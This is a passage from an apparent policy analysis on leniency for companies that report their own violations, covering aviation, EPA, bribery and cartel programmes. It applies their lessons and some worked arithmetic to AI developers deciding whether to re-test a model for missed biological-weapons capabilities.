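A company's self-report can lead to penalties for its employees. In 2004 Ryan Moshea, a pilot for the cargo airline Key Lime Air, twice had difficulty lowering his landing gear. He told mechanics, who blamed the cold weather, but he didn't enter the problem in the maintenance log as the rules required. Another pilot then had the same trouble, and the ground crew found damage. Key Lime disclosed the incidents to the FAA, including Moshea's missing log entries. The FAA didn't penalize the company or some of its employees, but it suspended Moshea for 60 days.

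The disclosure policy covered employees only if the violation resulted directly from a deficiency in the company's procedures, the employee had reported the violation to the company immediately, and the company had then told the FAA about both the violation and the deficiency. Moshea wanted to argue that he qualified, but the NTSB refused to hear the argument. In *Moshea v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the NTSB had wrongly decided that it lacked the power to consider the policy. The court didn't rule on whether he met the conditions.

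An AI engineer could end up in a similar position. Suppose managers set a tight release date, the engineer cuts a biology test short to meet it, and the company later blames an "incomplete evaluation by staff" in its self-report. The laws described so far would fine the company rather than her, but she could lose her job while the company got a reduced fine for self-reporting.

### What carries over to AI

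Pilots rarely profit from the mistakes they report. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude earns the same salary and would be in any resulting crash. A developer profits from mistakenly finding that a model falls below a capability threshold, and it would keep those gains if a regulator waived the whole penalty. The FAA's company programme has the same weakness, since an airline can save money by skipping maintenance and the 2009 circular did not provide for recovering the savings. EPA's practice of collecting the economic benefit of a violation suits AI developers better.

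A pilot's error is also usually over when she lands, whereas Model M would stay on sale. NASA passes on lessons without names, which is enough for the FAA to correct a misleading chart or repaint a runway, but not for an AI regulator that needs to know which model lacks safeguards. The company programme would suit that regulator better, because it requires the company to stop the violation and agree on a fix.

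Anonymity would also be harder to preserve for AI developers. Pilots' organisations supported the NASA system only after the FAA removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the planned database. With thousands of similar flights a day, the remaining details seldom identify anyone. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a report about a sudden jump in a model's biology scores might identify its developer even without a name.

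The purpose of the NASA system applies to AI much better than its immunity does. Flight 514 crashed partly because one airline's lesson never reached the others. If a developer discovers that a common test harness hides what models can do, its competitors may keep using it and wrongly record their models as below threshold. OpenAI published its harness problem in July 2026, but a developer that finds a similar flaw in a bioweapons test has good reasons to keep it private. A neutral body could collect such reports and warn everyone about the testing method without saying whose model exposed the flaw.

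Such a body would need to be independent of both regulators and developers. The EU's AI Office would be a poor choice because it is part of the Commission, which also imposes the fines. A government testing institute with no power to punish, such as AISI, seems closer to NASA, although it may rely on developers' goodwill for early access to models. NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from having continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. A comparable rule for AI would exclude many people who know how to test models, because they work or consult for developers.

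### What engineers could be offered

A neutral body could offer a developer's engineers confidentiality and a dated receipt, neither of which would make much sense for the developer itself. Anyone can file a NASA report, whereas SB 53's protections may not cover Model M's engineer. If she had a channel like NASA's and her managers buried her note, a receipt could help her show that she had raised the problem, and when, if the company later claimed that nobody had noticed.

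The waiver would protect her less than it protects a pilot, because she has no licence to lose. She would worry more about losing her job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Removing her name from the report might not hide her identity if only three people had run that test, so she would also need legal protection against retaliation. An in-house committee like the airlines' could give the company a chance to fix the problem and report itself. But somebody would have to represent the staff, and an AI company may have no union to do it.

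A regulator would also have to decide whether it could use her report against her employer. The FAA's ban on using reports applies to *any* enforcement action and also covers information derived from them. Under an equally broad rule, a developer could encourage its engineers to file every worrying result, much as Bond's airline handed out blank forms, and later argue that the regulator's evidence came from those reports. A ban that protected only the engineer would avoid this, but it would give managers a reason to discourage her from filing.

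Confidentiality also would not protect her in the worst cases. NASA forwards reports of crimes with the names attached. If she reported that her managers had lied to a federal agency about Model M, a body with the same rule would have to give her name to prosecutors. She would therefore need a lawyer and whistleblower protections before filing.

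## When does a smaller penalty make a developer look harder?

A smaller penalty for self-reporting makes a developer look harder only when outsiders have a good chance of finding the missed capability themselves and the developer would be fined if they did. Otherwise another test costs the developer more than it saves, however much the penalty is reduced. Economists worked out most of this reasoning in the 1990s for polluters and corporate criminals.

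### What a confession is worth

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) starts with someone who knows he has broken a rule. He will confess if the certain penalty for confessing is no higher than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. If the fine is 60 million euros and the chance of getting caught is 20%, keeping quiet costs him 12 million euros on average, so he will confess if the fine for confessing is 12 million or less.

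If the authority charges him exactly 12 million, breaking the rule costs him as much as before, so the offer doesn't encourage violations. The authority saves the cost of investigating people who confess, and anyone who dislikes risk is better off with a fixed fine than an uncertain one. In this simple case, the right discount is therefore one minus the chance of getting caught, or 80%. The discount should be small when the authority already has strong evidence. A complete waiver is too generous because it makes the violation cheaper than before.

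They also consider offences of differing seriousness. The authority should still examine people who confess to minor offences, but less often the more serious the offence they admit, and it need not examine those who confess to the worst. For an AI regulator, this means that reporting a modest miss in coding shouldn't protect a developer from questions about biology.

Kaplow and Shavell mention that one reason people don't confess is that they may not know what they have done. For example, a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Model M's developer is in a similar position, since it has to pay for a test before it has anything to confess.

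### How looking can make things worse

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, studied this problem for companies whose employees commit crimes. A company that watches its staff closely deters some crimes but also uncovers others, which add to its fines if it is penalized for every crime that comes to light. She proposed making the fine depend on how well the company had monitored its staff.

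*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability, where a company pays for whatever its employees do wrong, with duty-based liability, where it pays only if it failed in a duty such as monitoring or reporting. Strict liability is better at making a company take precautions and bear the full cost of its business, but duty-based liability is better at making it monitor, investigate and report, because doing so lowers its fine.

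Duty-based liability also makes a company's promises more believable. A company can promise its staff that it will investigate and report every crime, but the staff know that keeping the promise will be expensive once a crime has happened. AI developers have the same difficulty when they promise to re-test their models when the evidence changes, and a fine for ignoring that evidence gives managers a reason to keep the promise.

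Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, give a numerical example of a firm that must investigate before it can fix a violation. They suppose that the authorities catch 30% of violators that investigated themselves but only 15% of those that didn't, because an investigation leaves documents behind and gives employees something to report. If the violation does 18 million euros of harm and the fine is 60 million, a firm that investigated and fixed nothing expects to pay 18 million. That equals the harm, so the firm has the right incentive to fix the problem. A firm that never investigated expects to pay only 9 million. Investigating therefore doubles the expected fine for any problem the firm leaves unfixed. Compared with never investigating, finding and fixing the problem saves the firm 9 million in expected fines, half of the harm it prevents.

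Their solution in principle is a higher fine for firms that didn't look. In this example it would be 120 million, which gives an expected 18 million at a 15% chance of discovery. A regulator often can't tell who looked, so they suggest using how it found the violation as a clue. If documents turn up in 70% of the cases where a caught firm had investigated and 20% of the others, the regulator could charge 1⅓ times the harm when it finds documents and eight times the harm when it doesn't. Every firm's expected fine then equals the harm. (The article gives the lower multiple as one-third, which seems to be a slip, since the sums don't balance.)

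Under this approach, internal documents can help a developer, contrary to the usual instinct that they make things worse. An AI regulator following it would be more lenient toward a developer with thorough test logs than toward one with no records. The regulator would still have to read the documents, because some could count against the developer. If managers ignored the engineer's note about the better harness, for example, the note would show that they chose not to look.

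Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose what they call "inverse negligence", an extra fine for problems that the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. The firm can avoid the extra fine by investigating. To apply this, the regulator needs to know roughly what the fix costs and how much harm it prevents. Those amounts are hard to estimate for biological weapons, where the harm is very unlikely and potentially enormous.

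### Re-testing Model M

Model M's developer has to compare the cost of running a new biology test with the cost of not running it. Suppose that, after reading the engineer's note, its managers put the chance that the model has the dangerous capability at *q* = 0.1. The test costs *c* = 1 million euros. If it finds the capability, the stricter duties cost *K* = 30 million over the model's remaining time on sale. The fine for the miss is *F* = 60 million, the most the AI Act allows for a company of this size, and a self-report reduces it to a share *r* of *F*. The chance that outsiders find the capability, if it exists, is *p*. All these figures are invented except the maximum fine. Suppose also, for now, that the original tests were careless, so a fine is due.

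The expected cost of re-testing and reporting is *c* + *q*(*rF* + *K*), which comes to 4 million euros plus 6 million times *r*. A developer that doesn't look pays the fine and the cost of the stricter duties only if the capability exists and somebody else finds it, so its expected cost is *qp*(*F* + *K*), or 9 million euros times *p*.

| Share of the fine still owed after a self-report | Expected cost of re-testing and reporting | Looking pays if the chance of outside discovery is above |
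| --- | --- | --- |
| None | €4 million | 0.44 |
| 25% | €5.5 million | 0.61 |
| 50% | €7 million | 0.78 |
| All of it | €10 million | Never |

Without leniency, looking isn't worthwhile even if outsiders are certain to find out, because it costs more than the 9 million the developer would then expect to lose. A full waiver makes looking worthwhile only if the chance of outside discovery is above 44%. With the 75% discount that the EPA gives for violations found by chance, the threshold is 61%.

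If the chance of discovery is only 20%, ignoring the note costs the developer 1.8 million on average and looking costs at least 4 million, so no discount is large enough. With a full waiver, looking would become worthwhile if the fine for an undisclosed miss exceeded 170 million, or if the fine stayed at 60 million and the chance of discovery rose to 50%. The cartel programme also relies on the risk of discovery. Funding outside evaluators and whistleblower protection may therefore do more than a bigger discount to make developers look.

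The cost of the stricter duties is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the test. Even if the test were free, looking would save the developer money only if the chance of outside discovery were above one in three, because a developer that finds the capability must spend 30 million on duties it could otherwise hope to avoid. Leniency reduces the fine but not this spending. The cost of the test matters more when managers think a capability is unlikely. If they put the chance at 2% instead of 10%, the chance of outside discovery must be 89% before looking is worth the cost, even with a full waiver. Evidence such as the engineer's note can change the decision by making the capability seem more likely.

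### When there is no fine to reduce

An honest miss probably carries no European fine, so leniency gives the developer no extra reason to look. Re-testing still costs 4 million on average, and if the developer would also escape a fine for ignoring the engineer's note, not looking costs at most 3 million. The developer would then never choose to look, even if outsiders were certain to find the capability.

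If the regulator instead treats ignoring the note as careless, a developer that re-tests and reports owes nothing, while one that does nothing owes up to 60 million if outsiders find the capability. These payoffs match the top row of the table, so re-testing is worthwhile once the chance of outside discovery exceeds 44%. A negligence rule that covers ignored warnings therefore gives a careful developer the same incentive as a full waiver. Leniency matters mainly for developers whose first tests were careless, because a new test could expose the old mistake.

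### Reporting a capability the developer has found

Some developers will find a missed capability without having chosen to look for it, for example through a test that the law requires. The cost of that test no longer affects the decision to report. If the developer self-reports and the regulator waives the entire fine, it still pays 30 million for the stricter duties. If it conceals the result and the chance of outside discovery is 20%, it expects to lose 0.2 × 90 million, or 18 million. It therefore expects to save 12 million by concealing the result.

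To make reporting cheaper at that chance of discovery, the fine for concealment would have to exceed 120 million, twice the legal maximum in this example. If the Commission could add a second full fine for misleading information, the expected cost of concealment would only equal the cost of reporting. The regulator could instead pay the developer 12 million to come forward, but Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies might then allow misconduct to profit from reporting it.

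Running the test may also raise the chance of discovery, because more people then know the result. If the chance doubles from 20% to 40%, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's figures would suggest, concealment costs an average of 36 million and reporting becomes the better choice. Managers risk prosecution if they lie to a federal agency, which could deter them even when the company's fine would not.

Even if a regulator requires a test, the developer may not report what it finds. With a full waiver, a developer that has found the capability will report it if the chance of outside discovery is above one in three. With a 75% discount, the chance has to be above one in two.

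### Could a right to stay silent help?

If reporting bad results discourages testing, a regulator could let developers keep them private. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses that option for ordinary products. In its model, a firm can pay to learn how risky its product is, and customers will pay more for a safer one. A firm allowed to stay silent publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers trust a silent firm less, but they can't tell whether it hid a bad result or never tested, so hiding one can still be profitable.

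More firms test when disclosure is voluntary, because a firm that tests can hide a bad result and a firm that doesn't test looks more suspicious than it would if the law required disclosure. Society can be better off under either rule. When disclosure is voluntary, customers don't learn about bad results, but the extra testing produces more good results that they can use.

This is a weak argument for letting AI developers keep dangerous capabilities secret. In the model, silence helps only through the extra good news. For a biological-weapons test, the bad news matters far more, and the victims of an attack may have had nothing to do with the product. A developer might quietly add safeguards after a bad result, which the model leaves out because its firms choose their precautions before they test. But Model M's developer would save 30 million by not adding them.

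Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had concluded more simply that the law should make sellers disclose. Polinsky and Shavell likewise say that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if governments could perfectly control how much firms test, but governments can't. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. An AI rule could require a biology test without specifying a harness good enough to reveal what the model can do. A developer would then satisfy the rule and still have to decide whether to look further.

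Polinsky and Shavell's point about good news is more useful to an AI regulator. In the arithmetic above, a reassuring re-test earns the developer nothing. Suppose instead a verified clean result were worth 2 million euros, perhaps because government customers or insurers wanted to see one. Since nine in ten re-tests would be clean, the expected cost of looking with a full waiver would fall from 4 million to 2.2 million euros. Looking would then pay if the chance of outside discovery were above 24%, rather than 44%. That is a large improvement for a small reward, though someone independent would have to check that the test was serious.

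### The thin first test

Leniency also affects how hard a developer tests before release. Suppose the safeguards for Model M would have cost 20 million euros over its first six months on sale. A thorough test might have found the capability and forced the developer to pay for them. By running a thin test instead, the developer could sell the model without them for six months, then run the better test, report the miss and start paying for the safeguards.

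With a full waiver, the developer keeps the whole 20 million. With a 75% discount, it pays a fine of 15 million and is still 5 million ahead. Only a fine of at least a third of the maximum would remove the profit. The main risk for the developer is that outsiders find the capability during those six months, which would cost it the full 60 million. Even if early discovery also wiped out all the savings, the thin test would still be profitable on average with a full waiver for reporting in time, as long as the chance of early discovery was below 25%.

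A developer with little reason for concern gains little from this. If it sees a 10% chance that the capability exists, it saves at most 2 million on average. A developer that privately thinks the chance is 50% could save up to 10 million on average, so the temptation is greatest where a thorough test is most needed. The thin test may also be quicker, and an earlier release could be worth more than the safeguards cost.

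Arlen and Kraakman's preferred rule would reduce this problem. They want high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor and report, but those companies would still pay a substantial amount. Otherwise companies wouldn't pay for all the harm their activities cause, and they would do too much of those activities. For AI developers, that would mean releasing too many models after weak testing.

A regulator could instead waive the punishment but take back the 20 million, as EPA does with the economic benefit component of a fine. A developer would then save nothing on safeguards by running a thin test. But re-testing later would also become less attractive, because re-testing and reporting would cost 1 + 0.1 × (20 + 30), or 6 million. If the regulator also took back the 20 million after outside discovery, on top of the full fine, re-testing would save money only if the chance of discovery were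 above 55%. If the legal maximum of 60 million had to cover both the fine and the 20 million, that threshold would be 67%.

So a rule that discourages thin tests before release also gives developers less reason to correct them afterwards. This is partly offset because the savings grow by about 3.3 million a month in this example, so a developer that reports after two months would have to give back much less than one that waits for six. That rewards early reports, but it doesn't help a developer that has already waited and now has to decide whether to look.

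### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats the developer's choice as a single decision with one chance of discovery, although outsiders can look at the model every day. At 3.3 million a month, the 30 million for stricter duties represents nine more months on sale. A chance of discovery of a little over 6% a month adds up to about 44% over that time. But if outsiders find the capability halfway through, the developer has already avoided half the cost of the duties, so the chance of discovery that makes looking worthwhile with a full waiver rises from 44% to 53%. That figure would be lower if a longer infringement brought a higher fine, as it might in practice, or if the developer expected to deal with the same regulator over its next model.

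The calculation also assumes that the re-test is perfect. If it finds an existing capability only half the time, and a miss gives the developer no protection from a later fine, re-testing is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of outside discovery is above 56%. If the re-test instead found every real capability but wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, the developer would expect to spend another 1.35 million on unnecessary duties, and the threshold would be 59%.

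A different problem arises if a developer whose re-test finds nothing can never be fined for the miss. The test that finds half of the capabilities then becomes worthwhile when the chance of outside discovery exceeds 33%. But a sham test that costs 1 million and cannot find anything becomes worthwhile above 17%, because it still protects the developer from the fine. A regulator that offers this protection therefore has to check how thorough the re-test was.

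Reputation can strengthen or weaken the incentive to look. Suppose outside discovery costs the developer 60 million in lost customers and a self-report costs it 20 million. Looking then saves the developer money on average if the chance of discovery is above 40%, a slightly lower threshold than in the basic calculation. If a self-report also costs 60 million in lost customers, the threshold rises to 67%. A regulator that publishes every self-report under the developer's name could therefore undo much of the benefit of its discount. But keeping reports secret deprives customers of information about a model they may still be using.

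## Have such programmes made firms look harder?

The main studies of these programmes can't show whether leniency makes firms look harder, because researchers could count reports, inspections and pollution but could rarely count searches. They found that companies mostly reported minor violations to the EPA, and that inspectors visited those companies less often afterwards. One team also found less pollution at facilities that reported, but only at those that already had clean records.

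A rise in reports is hard to interpret. The number of reports a regulator receives equals the number of violations, times the share that companies find, times the share of those that they report. If 1,000 factories break a rule, 20% of them find out and 10% of those come forward, EPA gets 20 reports. Suppose a new penalty discount doubles that to 40. Twice as many factories may have searched, or the same number may have searched and twice as many reported what they found. Violations may also have doubled because the discount lowered the penalty.

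EPA did little to separate these possibilities. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) reported that the agency had formally evaluated its audit policy only once, in a 1999 survey of a small number of companies. The companies were mostly pleased with the policy, but all of them had already used it.

### Mostly paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had told EPA about actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the agency cited these totals as proof that the policy worked. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) took the roughly 3,400 violations in EPA's paper files on 137 audit-policy cases from 1994 to 1999, sorted them by type, and compared them with more than 18,000 cases that EPA had brought in the ordinary way over the same years.

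| | Companies reported it | EPA found it (administrative cases) | EPA found it (court cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting or record-keeping violations | 91.6% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

One provision, which requires companies to notify the authorities about hazardous substances, accounted for 58% of the reported violations. For example, the telephone company GTE reported 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of them were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The provision hardly appeared in EPA's ordinary cases.

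Large cases like GTE's distort the totals, since three of the 137 cases contained about 44% of the violations. But the pattern holds when Pfaff and Sanchirico count only the first violation in each case. Differences in which laws companies broke don't fully explain it either. The files allow a comparison of fines under the same provision for eight of the ten provisions that companies reported most often, and in six of those eight the average fine was lower for the reported violations.

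One weakness of the comparison is that EPA's ordinary cases reflect what its inspectors look for. If inspectors seldom check paperwork, those cases will include few paperwork violations, however common such violations are. Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the inspectors' choices as a fair guide to what EPA considers important. That seems reasonable, but the true mix of violations is unknown.

### Why companies might report only small things

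Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest several explanations, only some of which involve bad faith. One is that companies report minor violations as a "red herring", hoping that a regulator with hundreds of disclosures to count will leave them alone. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff whether this worked and got no clear answer.

Another explanation is the discount. Let *x* be the gravity component's share of the fine and *p* the chance that EPA finds the violation unaided. A company that reports and gets the full discount pays 1 − *x* of the fine, and one that keeps quiet pays *p* of it on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when *x* is greater than 1 − *p*, whatever the size of the fine.

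In GTE's case the gravity component was $2.38 million and the economic benefit only $52,264, so reporting was cheaper if GTE thought its chance of getting caught was above about 2%. For the factory with the late filter, the chance would have to be above 26%, because the economic benefit made up 26% of its fine. Since EPA collects the economic benefit even from companies that report, they have the least reason to report the violations that profited them most.

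The files contain some evidence for this. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in seven other reported cases, and in five of them it was 2% of the fine or less. But seven cases is a small sample, and the share is unknown in cases that companies did not report.

Paperwork probably also costs less to check than emissions, so a company that searched honestly but spent little would mostly find paperwork violations. The risk of private lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting more serious violations. A citizens' group generally can't sue over a late form that the company has corrected, but a company that admits to an illegal discharge may give the people it harmed grounds to sue.

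The study measures only reporting. A company that searched its plants, found a serious leak, repaired it and told nobody would have done most of what EPA wanted, but it would not appear in the data. Pfaff and Sanchirico think it possible, perhaps likely, that many companies audit themselves without disclosing anything. So the policy brought in few serious reports, but it may still have prompted many serious searches.

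### Do inspections prompt reports?

The arithmetic for Model M suggested that a discount works only if outsiders are likely to find the problem. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) tested a version of this on EPA's policy. It found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

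*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the audit policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that didn't use it and that regulators caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Larger companies used the policy more, again mostly for violations of reporting rules.

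The comparison group may explain the difference. Regulators had caught every company in it, so these companies had presumably attracted more attention than most. If inspections do push companies to confess, that effect will be hard to detect by comparing confessors with companies that regulators have already caught.

Stafford's results agree with Toffel's. She studied about 631,000 American facilities that handle hazardous waste, of which 325 reported an environmental violation to the EPA in 2001. Facilities that regulators had inspected more often over the previous five years were more likely to report.

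She also compared states with different laws, which comes closer to testing leniency itself. An otherwise typical facility was about twice as likely to report in states that waived penalties for companies that came forward, although its chance of reporting rose only from roughly 0.02% to 0.04% a year. Laws that only kept audit documents confidential had no clear effect on reporting. Leniency therefore seems to bring in more reports. But confidentiality laws might have led companies to search more without reporting more, which Stafford's data would not show.

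### A reward that EPA never promised

Companies that reported violations also got fewer inspections. Stafford estimated how a report in 2001 changed a facility's chance of an inspection in 2002.

| Type of facility | Chance of inspection without a report | Chance after a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical facility | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| Typical facility with no known violations in five years | 1.57% | 0.12% |
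| Typical facility with at least one known violation | 15.33% | 0.08% |

A facility with a clean record gained little, because it could already expect decades between inspections. A facility with a poor record went from an inspection about every six or seven years to almost none, at least for the following year. The reward was largest for the facilities regulators had most reason to watch. Stafford warns that such a facility could report something minor and then use its "enforcement holiday" to commit more serious violations.

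The size of the effect is uncertain. An inspection rate of 0.04% is too low to observe directly among only 325 reporting facilities, so the figure comes from a statistical model. The estimate relies on the assumption that state immunity laws affect whether a facility reports but not whether regulators inspect it. When Stafford looked only at the 35,000 or so largest producers of hazardous waste, she got a similar result with much weaker statistical support. She also didn't measure what facilities did during the quieter period, so her results show that companies had a motive for strategic disclosure but not whether they acted on it.

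Few companies seem to have used the opportunity to self-report. In 2001 about five in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities reported a violation, while regulators detected violations at one in 100. Regulators inspected just 3% of facilities and found violations at about a third of those. Inspectors pick likely offenders, so the rate elsewhere must be lower. But even if only one in thirty of the other facilities was breaking a rule, that would be about 20,000, compared with the 325 that came forward. Most of the violators that didn't come forward either hadn't looked for violations or had decided not to report them.

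Stafford's theoretical paper *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* examines what happens if a regulator rewards reports with fewer inspections. In the model, companies search more for accidental violations, and fix and report more of them. But some companies may start breaking rules on purpose, because reporting is a cheaper way to keep inspectors away than complying. Whether the environment benefits overall depends on which companies have high search costs and which have high compliance costs, and nobody has that data.

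### Do companies that report behave better afterwards?

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, looked for effects on pollution itself. They reasoned that voluntary reports help regulators identify companies that are serious about compliance, because admitting a violation costs money and may attract attention. Any company can adopt a code of conduct, but one that isn't serious about compliance should be less willing to report its own violations.

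Toffel and Short studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, those that reported violations and committed to policing themselves then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean past records, but they found no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again concluded that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after reporting.

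This is the best evidence that these programmes do more than get companies to report violations, because it measures what came out of the factories. One would expect fewer accidents if companies were checking their equipment more carefully, but there are other possible explanations. A factory that has just hired a competent environmental manager might report an old violation and pollute less even without the discount. EPA also requires companies to fix what they report and prevent it from happening again, which could reduce accidents even if nobody searched any harder.

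The two studies disagree about which companies are inspected less after self-reporting. Stafford found the biggest drop in inspections at facilities with poor records, while Toffel and Short found no significant drop there. The studies examined different laws, and air inspectors may be better than hazardous-waste inspectors at spotting a cynical report. If Toffel and Short are right, regulators distinguished sincere companies from the others fairly well, and a bad company gained little by confessing to something small. If Stafford is right, such companies gained the most. The published results don't settle the disagreement, because each study looked at inspections under only one law and some facilities may come under both.

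Oversight seems to matter after a company promises to police itself as well as before. According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, later work by Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep such promises when regulators watched them than when regulators threatened them. Audits that regulators imposed in settlements did not help.

### How closely EPA reads the reports

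Regulators need to read reports to tell good ones from bad. In June 2022 the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA’s System for Electronic Disclosure* concluded that the agency could not be sure it was effectively screening the more serious category of reports for signs of crime or imminent danger. The eDisclosure website responds to these reports only with an acknowledgement.

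EPA's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found that the agency had no formal written guidance for screening these reports and that the website was not designed to flag significant concerns (summarised in JD Supra's *Agency Watchdog*). Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System* adds that some reports did not seem to meet the policy's conditions.

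By then companies had filed over 2,800 reports through the website, according to Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022). That is roughly two per working day for a national agency, so volume alone is a poor excuse for the lack of follow-up. The review didn't test whether companies were abusing the system, but its findings make strategic disclosure more plausible, because a company could file a partial or ineligible report with little fear of follow-up. They also mean that the yearly totals include some reports that shouldn't count as successes.

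### The bribery cases nobody hears about

The Justice Department's numbers are much smaller. In November 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then Deputy Attorney General, announced that the foreign-bribery unit had received 30 voluntary disclosures during the 18 months of its pilot leniency programme, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. Seven matters had ended in declinations, or decisions not to prosecute. From 2016 to 2023 the department never published more than a handful of declinations under the policy in a year.

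The increase from 18 to 30 may not be due to the programme. If companies had been equally likely to report in both periods, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 6% of the time. The number of bribery prosecutors also increased when the programme began, which could have frightened companies into reporting even without leniency.

Nobody knows how many companies discovered bribery and kept quiet, so 30 reports could be most of what companies found or a tiny fraction of it. A company that finds a corrupt sales manager, fires him and says nothing leaves no public record. Prosecutors learn about it only if somebody else tells them, and the cases they learn about are probably not typical of the rest. The published declinations don't give the full number of reports either, because they leave out those that led to some other outcome.

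These counts measure reporting. They could reflect companies searching harder, searching as before but confessing more often, or confessing mainly when a whistleblower or journalist was about to expose them. The last explanation is hard to dismiss because several of the nine cases Gaskin examined had come to light in some other way before the company got credit.

### Cartels after 1993

Researchers have made more progress with cartels because they worked out how leniency should affect the number of cases over time. If leniency makes cartels easier to catch, authorities should discover more of them right after the change. Later, discoveries should fall, because fewer companies dare to form a cartel and there are fewer left to find.

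In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller looked for this pattern in the Justice Department's cartel indictments and similar charges over 20 years spanning the 1993 reform. Discoveries rose around the time of the reform and then fell below their earlier level. Using a model of how cartels form and collapse, he estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate of new cartel formation by 59%.

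The percentages depend on the model, since nobody can count the cartels that the authorities missed. There was also only one reform to study, and other changes in the early 1990s could have contributed. Still, a rise followed by a fall is hard to explain if companies were only confessing to cartels that were about to be discovered anyway, because there would then be little reason for new cartels to become rarer.

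Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the experimenter can see every cartel. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants played sellers who set prices and could agree to fix them, at the risk of a fine. When participants could escape the fine by reporting the cartel, fewer of them formed cartels, but the cartels that survived became more stable. Participants reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when the experimenters rewarded them for reporting.

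Neither study provides evidence about whether firms look harder, because members of a cartel already know they belong to one. The studies measure whether people break the law and whether they confess. Their results apply best to a feigned miss, where several people at a developer know about the ability and any of them could report it. They provide almost no evidence about a developer that would have to run an expensive test to learn whether it had a problem.

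### Fuselage cracks at Southwest

Pilots seldom have to search for their mistakes either, so the huge number of reports to NASA, and the jump when it took over from the FAA, are mainly evidence that pilots will report them when it is safe to do so. An airline, by contrast, has to inspect its own planes and records to discover that it has missed something, and it can decide how hard to look.

In the best-known failure of the FAA's company programme, the airline had already found its violation. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes. Under the programme's rules it should have stopped flying them until it had inspected them. The FAA's supervising inspector accepted the disclosure, but the planes made another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. The case became public because other FAA inspectors complained. In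 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's Inspector General, told Congress that April that the responsible FAA office had repeatedly accepted Southwest's disclosures of missed safety work without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problem. Southwest received leniency for each report, then reported much the same failure again.

A year later, his office warned in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) that weak guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse of the staff programme. These reviews show that a company can keep reporting its own violations without changing much if the regulator doesn't follow up. They examined how the FAA handled reports, so they don't show how hard airlines generally looked for violations, and one airline's conduct doesn't prove how the rest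 behaved.

### Which findings bear on searching

| Evidence | What it measures | How it bears on the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pfaff and Sanchirico: companies reported mostly paperwork | Reporting | Fits strategic disclosure, but also cheap and honest searches |
| Toffel: enforcement comes before reports | Reporting | Can't separate more searching from more confessing |
| Stafford: immunity laws raise reporting | Reporting | Can't separate them either |
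| Stafford: fewer inspections after a report | Regulators' response | Gives companies a motive for strategic disclosure |
| Toffel and Short: better performance after a report | Compliance | Supports more probing, mainly at facilities with clean records |
| Justice Department counts | Reporting | Can't tell, because nobody knows how many companies kept quiet |
| Miller: fewer new cartels after 1993 | Detection and compliance | Supports deterrence where people already know about the offence |
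| Southwest Airlines | Reporting and follow-up | Supports strategic disclosure in one case |

I think there is some evidence that companies probed more, but not much, and it comes from companies that were probably trying to comply anyway. The evidence for strategic disclosure mostly shows that companies had the opportunity, since they had good reasons to report small things and little to fear from doing so. Researchers haven't caught many companies doing this, partly because the violations they would be hiding are hard to find.

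Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed experiments that could have told the two apart. EPA could have announced in a few places that reporting a violation would not affect a company's chance of being inspected. If companies there had then mostly stopped reporting minor violations, they had probably been using those reports to keep inspectors away. EPA could also have tried reducing fines whenever a company's own audit helped inspectors find a violation, even if the company hadn't reported it.

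A regulator of AI developers would find it easier to measure searching directly. Nobody kept a central record of how often American factories audited themselves, but signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to keep records of their evaluations. If the AI Office offered a discount, it could ask each developer how many attempts it had run on its biology tests, and with which tools, before and after the offer. Developers might pad those numbers with easy tests once they knew the office was tracking them.

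## How have AI developers' own disclosures been treated so far?

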